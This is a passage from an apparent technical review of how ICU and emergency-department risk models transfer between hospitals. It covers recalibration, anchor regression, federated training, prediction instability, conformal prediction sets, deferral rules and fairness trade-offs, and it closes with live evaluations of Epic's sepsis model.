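The predicted and observed totals match, so the fitted shift is zero and every estimate stays wrong. A slope below 1 would help by bringing the high and low estimates closer together. However, if a patient with a lactate result and one without it both have an estimate of 10%, any recalibration will give them the same new estimate, although their true risks differ. Pike makes the same distinction when he warns that a model may work for new patients but not under new measurement practices. Correcting such errors requires changing how the model uses its inputs.

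### Anchor regression

Researchers can also try to prevent the problem during training. Anchor regression discourages a model from relying on links that vary between sites, such as the one between noradrenaline and death.

It works with residuals, which are the recorded outcomes minus the model's predictions. If a model relies on one hospital's prescribing habits, its residuals may average above zero at some sites and below zero at others. Ordinary regression minimises the sum of squared residuals. Anchor regression minimises this instead:

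sum of squared residuals + (γ − 1) × sum over sites of [number of records × (mean residual)²]

The researcher chooses γ, and a value of 1 gives ordinary regression. In an invented example, two models predict a blood result at two hospitals, each with 100 records.

| | Squared residuals | Mean residuals | Total when γ = 1 | Total when γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | +0.20 and −0.20 | 20 | 52 |
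| Model B | 25 | +0.05 and −0.05 | 25 | 27 |

Ordinary regression selects A because it is more accurate overall. With γ at 5, the method selects B because its errors are more similar at the two hospitals. For linear models, and under certain assumptions, the method minimises the worst error at new sites that differ in the same ways as the training sites do from each other, but by more. This protection doesn't extend to kinds of difference that are absent from the training sites.

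*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien et al., 2026) extends anchor regression to boosted trees, a method called anchor boosting. Each new tree reduces the sites' average errors as well as the errors for individual patients. Anchor regression's theoretical guarantee does not cover trees, so the evidence for anchor boosting is experimental.

They tested both methods on nine ICU databases with about 400,000 patients. They tested on each of the six databases that cover mainly adult intensive care, including eICU and MIMIC-IV, after training on the other five. They used the other three databases, which are less similar, only for testing: NWICU from the Chicago area, one from a children's hospital in China, and one of patients with suspected infections at a Chinese hospital. The models predicted kidney injury, circulatory failure, and blood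 levels of lactate and creatinine (a sign of kidney function).

Anchor boosting lowered the mean squared error of creatinine predictions 24 hours ahead by about 1% on eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU, and by about 3% on the children's database. The paper reports no comparable gain on the other four databases. The linear version lowered this error by 1% to 3% on the Salzburg data and the two Chinese databases. Anchor boosting also raised the AUPRC for predicting kidney injury by about 1% on some databases and 4% on the children's database.

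These gains look tiny, so the researchers also asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model of its own. On several databases, matching the best anchor model took about twice as many local patients as matching the ordinary one. On the children's database, where the percentage gain was largest, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients could match any of the external models, so a children's hospital would do better to collect those records than to tune γ.

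The gains are also somewhat optimistic, because the best value of γ differed between databases and a hospital without local outcomes can't identify it. Choosing γ by leaving out one training database at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which the researchers consider too small for the least similar hospitals. Anchor methods therefore offer a modest improvement that is hardest to obtain at the hospitals where it would help most. Their results are still better than those of the five algorithms Rockenschaub and colleagues tested, though the two studies used different tasks and measures.

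### Why eICU's regions left little to repair

Methods like these can help only if the new site differs from the training sites. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) tested eight training methods, including ordinary pooled training. They trained models on data from eICU hospitals in the Midwest, West and Northeast, then predicted deaths at hospitals in the South from the first 48 hours of data.

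| Training | AUROC in the South |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the other three regions | 0.879 |
| Seven methods designed to generalise | 0.856 to 0.876 |
| Ordinary training on the South only | 0.852 |
| Ordinary training on all regions | 0.878 |

The model trained on the other regions did at least as well as one trained in the South, so there was no drop in performance for adaptation to correct. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the South probably does not have a different data distribution for this task. Each region includes many hospitals, and all the hospitals used the same telehealth service. The other three regions also supplied about 18,000 patients, compared with fewer than 11,000 in the South. Strengthening the penalty for differences in the models' behavior across regions lowered performance in the South because it removed useful information.

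They then deliberately created a severe difference by adding a column that usually matched the outcome in the training regions but usually contradicted it in the South. Ordinary training fell to an AUROC of 0.305, worse than chance, and the best alternative reached only 0.400. When the researchers chose the settings using a group of hospitals where the column was uninformative, ordinary training reached 0.678 and the best alternative 0.733. Validation data more similar to the new hospital's helped far more than a special algorithm did.

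Regional results don't rule out problems at individual hospitals or for other outcomes. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) predicted readmission across eICU institutions and found an AUROC of 0.513 for its basic model, compared with 0.693 for a reference model that didn't have to transfer between hospitals. The paper's own method reached 0.621, closing about 60% of the gap. The basic model was barely better than chance and may have had problems unrelated to the transfer, so it is doubtful that the transfer accounts for the whole gap.

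### When to refit and when to start again

A hospital with some local outcomes can refit an external model instead of only recalibrating it. For linear models, Londschien and colleagues fit the weights to local patients, with a penalty for moving far from the external weights. For boosted trees, they keep the splitting rules and update only the values at the ends of the branches, which takes fewer patients than learning new rules. Suppose a branch for patients who breathe more than 20 times a minute adds 0.4 to the score, but the value estimated from local data alone is 0.1. If the old value has a weight of 60%, the refitted branch adds 0.28.

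The best approach depends on the amount of local data, and the researchers describe three regimes:

1. With very few local patients, the hospital should use the external model only. Refitting would mostly add noise.
2. With more patients, it should refit the external model.
3. With a great many, it should train on local data only, because the external data no longer add anything.

For five of the six main databases, a model trained from scratch needed roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients to match a model trained on the external data. The second regime begins with fewer local patients than this, at a number that varies with the task and the database, and the third begins at around 10,000 to 50,000. Results were more extreme for the Salzburg database and the three less similar ones. On the children's database, a model trained from scratch needed only about 100 local patients to match the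 external one at predicting lactate or creatinine.

Several of the databases contain fewer than 30,000 patients, so the researchers extended some curves beyond the available data, and the upper figures are rough. Models tested on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV were also trained on other patients from the same Boston hospital, which probably makes external data look more valuable there than they would be at an unfamiliar hospital.

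The average eICU hospital contributed 966 stays, which is below the low end of the range. At hospital 73, a local model still performed worse than the transferred model after 2,400 patients. A typical hospital should therefore expect to start from a model trained elsewhere.

The choice of model also affects how much local data a hospital needs. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compares how well six kinds of model transfer between MIMIC-IV and a university hospital in Dresden. The models predicted death, long stays and readmission from 28 routine measurements, with local training sets of 250 to 16,000 patients. Logistic regression, decision trees and additive models (which give each input its own curve but mostly leave out interactions) lost less performance when transferred than boosted trees and neural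 networks, and needed less local data to perform well. The paper's significance tests reuse the same patients 25 times, so they overstate the strength of the evidence, but the result is plausible because flexible models can learn more of the patterns specific to one hospital. A hospital with a few hundred patients should at least compare a model trained elsewhere with a simple one trained on its own data.

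### How much does more external data help?

In *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2026) tried to improve transfer through scale. They pretrained a model, ICareFM, on 650,000 stays from the United States, Europe and China. It learned to predict when events would occur, so that it could later estimate outcomes for which it had no specific training. ICareFM did better than conventional models and other recent pretrained ones, including at hospitals that were not in its training data.

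In a 2025 version of this work, Burger and colleagues found that quadrupling the external data improved predictions about as much as doubling the local data. The value of external data therefore grows roughly with the square root of their quantity. If 100,000 external stays are worth 3,000 local patients, 400,000 would be worth 6,000, and 1.6 million would be worth 12,000. A hospital that already has some records can often collect more of them more easily than it can find another million external stays.

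The group now measures local patient equivalence, the number of labelled local patients that a hospital's own model needs to match ICareFM. A talk announced by CAIM (2026) describes a test of this kind at the Robert Bosch hospital in Germany, with data from 15 other sources and over 1.1 million stays in total. Earlier estimates for ICareFM were several thousand local patients, close to the range for anchor boosting. This similarity suggests that a much larger model hasn't removed the need for local data.

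Other pretrained models support this view:

- *TWICE* had an average AUROC of 0.830 over 17 tasks at its home hospitals, but 0.737 on MIMIC-IV and 0.763 on eICU. The best conventional model lost slightly less on MIMIC-IV and more on eICU.
- *PULSE-ICU* (2025), pretrained on MIMIC-IV, averaged only about 0.65 on external databases. Fine-tuning on local data raised this by 0.20 to 0.25.
- In a test on the Swiss HiRID data, *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2024) found that pretraining elsewhere helped most when the local dataset was small or medium-sized.

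Performance at a new hospital also depends on the starting model. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* found that a model pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients transferred better to MIMIC-IV than one pretrained on data from a Toronto children's hospital. The Stanford model also transferred better to the children's hospital than a model pretrained on MIMIC-IV did.

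When a supplier keeps updating one model as it moves between hospitals, fitting the model to the newest hospital can undo what it learned at earlier ones. *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability* (2026) reduces this loss by mixing in data from patients at earlier hospitals, which means passing some records from one hospital to the next. A hospital that adapts its own copy can ignore the problem, since it doesn't need the model to work anywhere else.

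### Training together without sharing records

Federated training lets hospitals build a model together without sharing patient records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends only the weights to a central server. The server averages them, usually counting each hospital in proportion to its number of patients, and sends the result back for another round. If one weight is 0.12 at a hospital with 6,000 patients and 0.20 at one with 2,000, the shared weight becomes 0.14.

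*Early prediction of the risk of ICU mortality with Deep Federated Learning* (2022) found that federated training matched training on pooled records and was substantially better than training at each hospital alone. In *Federated Learning in Multi-Center Critical Care Research* (2022), Mehrjou, Soleymani and colleagues studied federated training across eICU hospitals of very different sizes. When many small hospitals took part, the model could overfit, but updating it on smaller batches of patients prevented this.

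In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test on 122,251 hospital stays with early intensive care from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and MIMIC-IV. They pretrained a model to predict the next event in each patient's record, then used its summary of the first 24 hours to predict 12 later outcomes. LightGBM, in the table below, is a boosted tree program.

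| Model | AUROC at its own site | AUROC at another site | AUROC when trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.776 |
| LightGBM | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.795 |
| Pretrained event model | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.816 |

The paper's description suggests that, after pretraining the model at one site, the researchers fitted its final prediction step on the test site's own patients. If so, the pretrained model belongs with the refitted models. Its performance seems to drop far less between hospitals than that of LightGBM, which was not fitted on the test site's patients (0.025 compared with 0.079), but this wouldn't show that a hospital could use the pretrained model without local outcomes.

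Pooling all three sites' records raised the pretrained model's AUROC by only 0.006, which leaves little room for federated training to improve it. With shorter training, the average AUROC was 0.787 for local models, 0.800 for pooled training and 0.781 for federated training. Most of the benefit of repeatedly averaging the weights came within five to ten rounds. A more elaborate way of combining the weights lowered the AUROC by more than 0.13, so the choice of method can affect performance more than the decision to collaborate.

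The shared model's advantage was clearest when the researchers limited the local data. With few local examples, a model trained at the other two sites generally did better than a local one, but the local model caught up after about 3,000 examples. This probably explains much of the difference from the earlier studies. Federated training helps small hospitals most, but only if a large hospital takes part.

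### How much local data to collect first

The number of patients with the outcome limits what a hospital can adjust. For an intercept shift, the 95% margin of error in log-odds is roughly 1.96 / √(number of patients with the outcome), or slightly more when risks vary widely. The table shows this margin for a patient whose true risk is 10%, when the death rate is 5.5%.

| Deaths | ICU stays needed | Likely range of the recalibrated estimate |
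|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 450 | 7% to 14% |
| 100 | about 1,800 | 8% to 12% |
| 400 | about 7,300 | 9% to 11% |

A sensible first target is 200 patients with the outcome, half for adjusting the model and half for testing it afterwards. That takes about 3,600 ICU stays at a death rate of 5.5%, or about 1,300 at Amsterdam's 15.8%. An ED where 5.93% of visits have the critical outcome would need about 3,400 visits, which a busy department sees in a few weeks.

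The studies above suggest this order of work, although the cut-offs are approximate:

1. With fewer than about 100 patients with the outcome, keep the external model's weights. Compare expected with observed deaths, and shift the intercept only if the gap is too large to be chance.
2. With 100 or more for adjustment, fit the intercept and then the slope. Check the estimates separately for patients with and without important tests, since the overall totals can hide opposite errors.
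3. From about 1,500 local patients, also try a refitted model and a simple local one. Choose between them on validation patients, and keep the test patients for the final check.
4. From about 10,000, add a flexible model trained only on local data. Drop the external model if it no longer improves the results.

A hospital whose patients differ greatly from the training patients, such as a children's hospital, should try a local model much sooner. A small general hospital may never reach the first target. At a 5.5% death rate, the average eICU hospital would have had about 53 deaths, so it would need to pool its test results with similar hospitals or wait several years.

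## Reliability for individual patients and for groups of patients

After recalibration, a model's risk estimates can be right on average but wrong for individual patients. Suppose 100 patients each have an estimated risk of 10%, and 10 of them die. The estimates are well calibrated, but the group might contain 50 patients with a true risk of 2% and 50 with a true risk of 18%. A calibration plot can't reveal this, because we can observe whether a patient dies but not the patient's true risk. Averaging can also hide errors for whole groups, such as older patients or those with a particular type of insurance.

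### Why good models give one patient different risks

Some models give different estimates for the same patient because they use different inputs. If a model uses only age and breathing rate, its estimate for the 71-year-old woman with the cough is in effect based on everyone of her age who breathes that fast. A model that also uses her lactate result bases its estimate on a different group and may give a different answer, although both models can be right on average. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) describes a comparison of two ICU mortality scores on 11,320 patients. The scores had similar discrimination and calibration, but their estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points for 19.8% of patients.

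Even models with the same inputs and training data can give the same patient different risk estimates. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and processes the patients in random order, both set by a number called the random seed. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records* (2019), Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues trained 200 recurrent networks on MIMIC-III, changing only the seed. The networks' AUROCs for death in hospital averaged 0.862, with a standard deviation of only 0.003. Yet at the extreme, the estimates for a single patient spanned 57.5 percentage points. The researchers also found patients whom some networks would flag and others would not.

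Retrained networks disagree more about which patients are at higher risk when the outcome is rare. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, retrained networks ten times on Stanford records. Based on the rank correlations they reported, two of these networks would put about 3% of pairs of patients in opposite orders for emergency admissions, and about 21% for diabetes admissions, which had only 701 cases in five million training records.

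More training data and simpler models both reduce the problem. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained each model 100 times and measured the range that held the middle 95% of each patient's estimates. These are their results for simulated patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%.

| Training patients | What changed between runs | Logistic regression | Two-layer neural network |
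|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | The training patients | 26 points | 49 points |
| 5,000 | The training patients | 8 points | 15 points |
| 500 | Only the seed | 0 points | 14 points |

In this example, the effect of the seed is less than a third as large as that of new training patients, although the paper calls the two comparable.

A wide range of risk estimates matters most when it crosses the decision threshold. Miller and Blume also report how often two retrained models make different decisions about the same patient. If 70 of 100 models flag a patient, 42% of the possible pairs of models differ. In data from a heart attack trial, the estimates varied most for high-risk patients, but these estimates were often so far above the 7% threshold that the decision stayed the same. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* describes a similar index, which compares a model's decision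 with those of models refitted to bootstrap samples.

Stable estimates can still be wrong. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) used a bootstrap to put a 90% interval around each estimated risk of death in hospital for 54,473 MIMIC-IV ICU stays. It then compared pairs of patients in which one died and the other survived.

| Model | AUROC | Patient who died clearly higher | Intervals overlap | Survivor clearly higher |
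|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.772 | 67.8% | 17.0% | 15.2% |
| Random forest | 0.814 | 63.7% | 28.8% | 7.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.835 | 56.7% | 39.5% | 3.8% |

Logistic regression has the fewest overlaps, but it ranks the wrong patient clearly higher four times as often as gradient boosting does. Stability is a good reason to choose between two models only when they are about equally accurate, as Miller and Blume also recommend.

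### Ensembles and unusual patients

An ensemble averages the estimates of several models. When Lopez-Martinez and colleagues averaged their networks for emergency admissions, the share of pairs ranked in opposite orders fell from about 3% to 1%. Staff need to see the spread as well as the average, since an average of 20% could mean that every model estimated about 20%, or that half estimated 5% and half 35%. An alternative that needs less computation is to train one network in which some weights are probability distributions, then draw from them repeatedly. Dusenberry and colleagues found that this gave similar spreads and almost the same AUROC as their 200 networks (0.861 against 0.864).

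An estimate can be wrong even when the spread is narrow, because every model can make the same mistake. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained groups of 50 networks to classify medical images. When they withheld predictions on which too few networks agreed, accuracy on the remaining images improved, but all the networks misclassified some images in the same way. Similarly, every model in an ensemble trained in Boston could underestimate risk at a hospital that rarely measures lactate.

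Software can also check whether a new patient resembles the training patients, for instance by measuring the distance to the most similar ones. *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models* tested a related score on a model that predicts in-hospital stroke in patients with acute heart disease. The model underestimated risk in the 1% of patients with the highest unreliability scores and ranked them by risk less accurately, but was well calibrated for everyone else. A check on inputs can't detect when a familiar pattern, such as a missing lactate result, has a different meaning at a new hospital.

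### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single estimate with a set of outcomes that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The method needs calibration patients, who have known outcomes and did not contribute to training. Here is a small example with 19 of them:

1. Give each calibration patient a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A survivor with an estimated risk of 5% scores 0.05, and a patient who died with the same estimate scores 0.95.
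2. Sort the scores. Suppose the 17 survivors score between 0.01 and 0.35, and the two patients who died score 0.60 and 0.85.
3. Multiply the number of patients plus one by 90%, which gives 18. The 18th smallest score, 0.60, becomes the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score would be 0.60 or less.

| Estimated risk of death | Score if she survives | Score if she dies | Prediction set |
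|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 0.097 | 0.903 | Survives |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Survives or dies |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.30 | Dies |

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 19, her true score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 18 is 18/20, or 90%. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model will produce more sets that contain both outcomes. A set can also be empty. With a cut-off of 0.40, neither outcome would qualify for the patient with a 50% risk.

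The coverage guarantee is an average over all patients, so coverage can be low among those with a rare outcome. If 9% of patients die, always predicting survival covers 91% of patients but none of those who die. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports a result close to this in 106,488 records from 82 eICU hospitals. With boosted trees and a 90% target, the method covered 89.5% of all patients but only 16.1% of those who died.

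The coverage of deaths also depended on the scale of the estimates. Multiplying the predicted odds by four raised this coverage to 59.3%, and dividing them by four lowered it to 2.4%, although the AUROC stayed the same and overall coverage hardly changed. Balancing the training data multiplies the odds in a similar way and could therefore change which patients are covered. Using separate cut-offs for each outcome and level of risk raised the coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients then had both outcomes in their prediction set, which gives staff no guidance.

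Patients at a new hospital come from a different population than the calibration patients, so the guarantee doesn't apply. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) moved five kidney disease models from one public dataset to the demonstration version of MIMIC-IV. Coverage fell to 21–25%, against a target of 90%. This was a deliberate stress test on a small dataset, so it doesn't show how far coverage usually falls.

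Good overall coverage across many hospitals can hide poor coverage at individual hospitals. If the target is 90% and a method covers 80% of patients at one hospital and 100% at another of the same size, the combined coverage is exactly on target. In their study, You and colleagues set separate cut-offs for patients with and without a particular measurement, such as urine output. When they pooled the test patients, this brought coverage in those two groups closer to the target by a median of 1.9 percentage points across six combinations of dataset and model. Within individual eICU hospitals, the gain was at most about half a percentage point, and with boosted trees coverage moved slightly further from the target.

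### Deferring uncertain cases to a clinician

A hospital can accept a model's confident predictions and send the rest to a clinician. Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, tested whether such a rule should also consider how well the software explains each prediction. They gave every prediction three scores between 0 and 1: confidence (C), quality of explanation (E) and agreement with guidelines (S). Confidence is the probability of the more likely outcome, so estimated risks of 20% and 80% both give 0.80. The rule accepts a prediction when:

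0.60C + 0.44E + 0.16S ≥ 0.70

In the main test, a logistic regression predicted which of 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients would stay in the ICU for more than three days. The explanation score averaged 0.374 and the guideline score 0.666, and both barely varied between patients. At those averages, the rule accepts any prediction with confidence above about 0.71.

| | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Deferred | Errors among deferred |
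|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 765 | 141 (18.4%) | 235 | 81 (34.5%) |
| Confidence only | 765 | 140 (18.3%) | 235 | 82 (34.9%) |

The two rules made the same decision for 99.4% of patients. They always agreed in 18 further combinations of database, outcome and model, but this was inevitable because the researchers had given each model a single explanation score and a single guideline score. The study therefore shows that these particular scores added nothing. A score that varied with the quality of each explanation might do better.

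Error rates for gradient boosting show the same contrast between accepted and deferred cases.

| Outcome | Training data | Test data | Accepted | Error rate, accepted | Error rate, deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-IV | 89.1% | 5.5% | 34.8% |
| Death in hospital | MIMIC-IV | eICU | 80.4% | 5.4% | 35.7% |
| Death in hospital | eICU | MIMIC-IV | 70.4% | 4.8% | 34.3% |
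| ICU stay over three days | MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-IV | 39.1% | 9.0% | 31.8% |
| ICU stay over three days | eICU | eICU | 48.7% | 10.5% | 34.3% |

The low error rates for death can still include many missed deaths. In the second row, about 217 of the 4,020 accepted predictions were wrong, and about 460 of the 5,000 patients died. Most of those errors were probably missed deaths, because few patients have an estimated risk high enough for a confident prediction of death. The rule may therefore have accepted a confident prediction of survival for almost half of the patients who died.

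Yu and colleagues also used a statistical test to choose confidence thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted predictions within a set limit with 95% probability. With a limit of 10%, the mortality models could still accept 86% to 97% of predictions. But only 10.9% of the MIMIC-IV patients and 9.2% of the eICU patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would nearly meet that limit in MIMIC-IV and would meet it in eICU. A hospital predicting death would do better to limit the share of deaths that the model misses. The limit was much harder to meet for long ICU stays, where the main model could accept only 15% of predictions on average, even with a limit of 20%. Like the conformal guarantee, the guarantee on the error rate assumes that future patients resemble the calibration patients.

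Deferral helps only if clinicians handle the deferred cases well. Yu and colleagues assumed that clinicians would correct 80% of the errors in these cases, which would cut total errors from 222 to 157. But *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told that a model had withheld its prediction missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model.

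### Measured differences between groups

In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) measured errors by ethnicity, sex and insurance in a recurrent network that predicts ICU deaths in MIMIC-IV. At a threshold of 50%, the original model's false positive rate was about 31% for patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, and about 23% for those on Medicaid or other insurance. The researchers then retrained the last part of the network on equal numbers of patients from each combination of the three characteristics.

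| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,997 | 304 | 10.1% | 74.7% | 20.6% |
| Black women on Medicare | 113 | 18 | 15.9% | 94.4% | 11.6% |
| Black women with other insurance | 106 | 5 | 4.7% | 40.0% | 18.8% |
| "Other" ethnicity | 666 | 116 | 17.4% | not given here | 28.2% |

Sensitivity for all Black patients was 80.5%, which does not show the gap between the two groups of Black women. That gap is very uncertain because it compares 17 of 18 deaths detected in one group (95% interval 74% to 99%) with 2 of 5 in the other (12% to 77%). Small numbers also limited Singh and colleagues' comparison of missed deaths by race.

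Another method in the study, which gave some training patients more weight, brought false positive rates close to zero in every group. But the model's median sensitivity across ethnic groups was only about 15% to 45%, so the low false positive rates alone do not show that it is fair.

The random seed can affect groups as well as individuals. Among the 200 networks that Dusenberry and colleagues trained, those with a higher AUPRC for men tended to have a lower one for women (correlation −0.44). Estimates also varied more between networks for older patients, who died more often, and slightly more for women than for men. A hospital that picks one network by its overall score could therefore favour one sex by accident.

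Researchers can use MIMIC-IV-ED to compare how well ED admission models perform across groups defined by race and sex. Comparing performance by language or insurance is harder because these data are missing for patients who have never been admitted. Excluding those patients would remove many of the people whom staff sent home, and most of the information about false alarms.

### Why calibration and error rates can't all be equal

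A model can be perfectly calibrated in two groups and still have very different error rates (sensitivity and false positive rate) in them.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 5% and another 1,000 a risk of 30%. Both risks are exactly right for their groups, and the model flags the patients at 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 30% risk | 400 | 100 |
| Patients with the outcome | 150 | 75 |
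| Found by the model | 120 | 30 |
| False alarms | 280 | 70 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 8% |

No estimate is wrong, but the model misses 60% of the patients with the outcome in group B and 20% in group A. The four quantities are linked:

false positive rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − positive predictive value) / positive predictive value × sensitivity

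If two groups have the same positive predictive value and sensitivity but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false alarms. To reach 80% sensitivity in group B, the hospital would also have to flag two-thirds of the patients with a 5% risk. That would raise group B's false positive rate to 69%, far above group A's. Al Noman and colleagues cite proofs by Chouldechova and by Pleiss and colleagues that calibration and equal error rates generally conflict.

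The higher false positive rate for patients of "other" ethnicity in MIMIC-IV could therefore result from their higher death rate alone, or the model could be overestimating their risk. Only a calibration check within the group can distinguish between these explanations.

If an alarm's threshold is based on the relative harms of missed events and false alarms, calibration within each group should come first, because otherwise the same threshold means a different trade-off for each group. A large gap in sensitivity between groups still needs investigation. If the model has less useful information about one group, better measurements might separate that group's high-risk patients from the rest, which would improve sensitivity without more false alarms.

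### When the measurements are biased

Calibration checks depend on accurate records. In Sax and colleagues' study, nurses undertriaged Black patients more often, so a Black patient at level 3 may on average be more ill than a White patient at level 3. Suppose 6% of Black patients and 4% of White patients at that level have the critical outcome, and a fifth of the training patients are Black. A model that uses the triage level but not race would estimate 4.4% for both groups, which is too low for Black patients and too high for White patients. A calibration check by race would reveal this error if the outcome was recorded correctly.

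The check fails when the same bias affects the label, as it would if the model predicted the nurse's triage level. The bias can also affect ICU admission, though less directly. If undertriaged patients wait longer and staff are slower to recognise how ill they are, some who needed intensive care will have the label "no".

Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, can cause both problems because they more often read too high in patients with darker skin. If a patient's true saturation is 90% but the device shows 94%, NEWS2 gives her one point instead of three, and a model that uses the reading will also tend to underestimate her risk. Staff who see 94% may not give her oxygen or move her to the ICU, so her record may contain no sign that she needed either. If researchers also use oximeter readings to label which patients lacked oxygen, the input and the label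 contain the same error, and the model can look accurate and well calibrated for a group whose illness it misses. Comparing the readings with oxygen measured in arterial blood can reveal the error, but only in patients for whom staff ordered that test.

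## Testing a model in live care

Almost all the tests described so far used finished records. In live care, a model makes its estimates while staff are still entering the data, and its flags help only if someone responds to them. A cautious hospital tests this process in stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal that MIMIC-IV-ED and eICU can't |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The model scores current patients, but staff don't see the results | Late or missing data, alarms per day, accuracy on today's patients |
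| Supervised pilot | A few staff use the scores while a project team watches | Whether staff understand the alarms, how they respond and how much time it takes |
| Controlled trial | Staff get alarms for some patients or wards but not others | Whether the alarms help or harm patients |
| Monitoring | Everyone uses the model and the hospital keeps measuring | Changes in patients, records or staff behaviour |

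When data entry is delayed, for example, a retrospective test that relies on measurement times can use readings that staff had not yet entered at the time of the prediction. A live model would not have those readings.

### Running a model silently

Dutta and colleagues compared sepsis definitions by silently running version 2 of Epic's model at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system from March to August 2024. The model scored every adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. At a threshold of 9, it flagged 82.4% of the patients who had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition, but only 11.4% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That is about 37,000 false alarms in 168 days, or 25 a day at the average hospital, even counting each visit only once.

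The model also ranked patients much better in some departments than in others. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the ED, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in the ICU. A hospital that learns this before anyone sees an alarm can still change the alarm threshold or decide not to use the model in the ICU.

Researchers can also use live data to compare a model with the staff it is meant to help. At six EDs in New York's Mount Sinai system, triage nurses recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted, and a model made the same prediction for 46,912 visits. According to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), the nurses had a sensitivity of 64.8% and the model 70.8%. The published figures imply that, for every 1,000 visits with about 196 admissions, the model would correctly predict 12 more admissions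 than the nurses and raise about 27 fewer false alarms. The study doesn't show whether knowing about an admission earlier gets patients a bed sooner.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using version 1 of this model when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre and finds an AUROC of 0.63. The results below are for an alert threshold of 6.

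| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight of its flags were false alarms. Staff had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged. The hospital would therefore have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

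Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap between those figures and Michigan's comes from the label, because Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which a researcher called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies of the model and also finds a lower AUROC than Epic reported, with a pooled value of 0.65. Epic told TechTarget that the review mostly covers its first-generation models and that hospitals can now adapt the sepsis model to their own patients.

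Version 2, released in 2022, is a boosted tree model that each hospital tunes on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated it in live use across 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model would find 60% of the sepsis cases it had a chance to predict.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
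|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded because they began before a usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share found if these cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% on the same patients. But the last two rows show a weakness that the AUROC doesn't reflect. In the first hour, the model's scores are unreliable until a blood count result arrives, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then, which a hospital can't do.

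The thresholds also differ so much that one hospital can't copy another's. Michigan would miss many more patients if it used Emory's threshold of 37.

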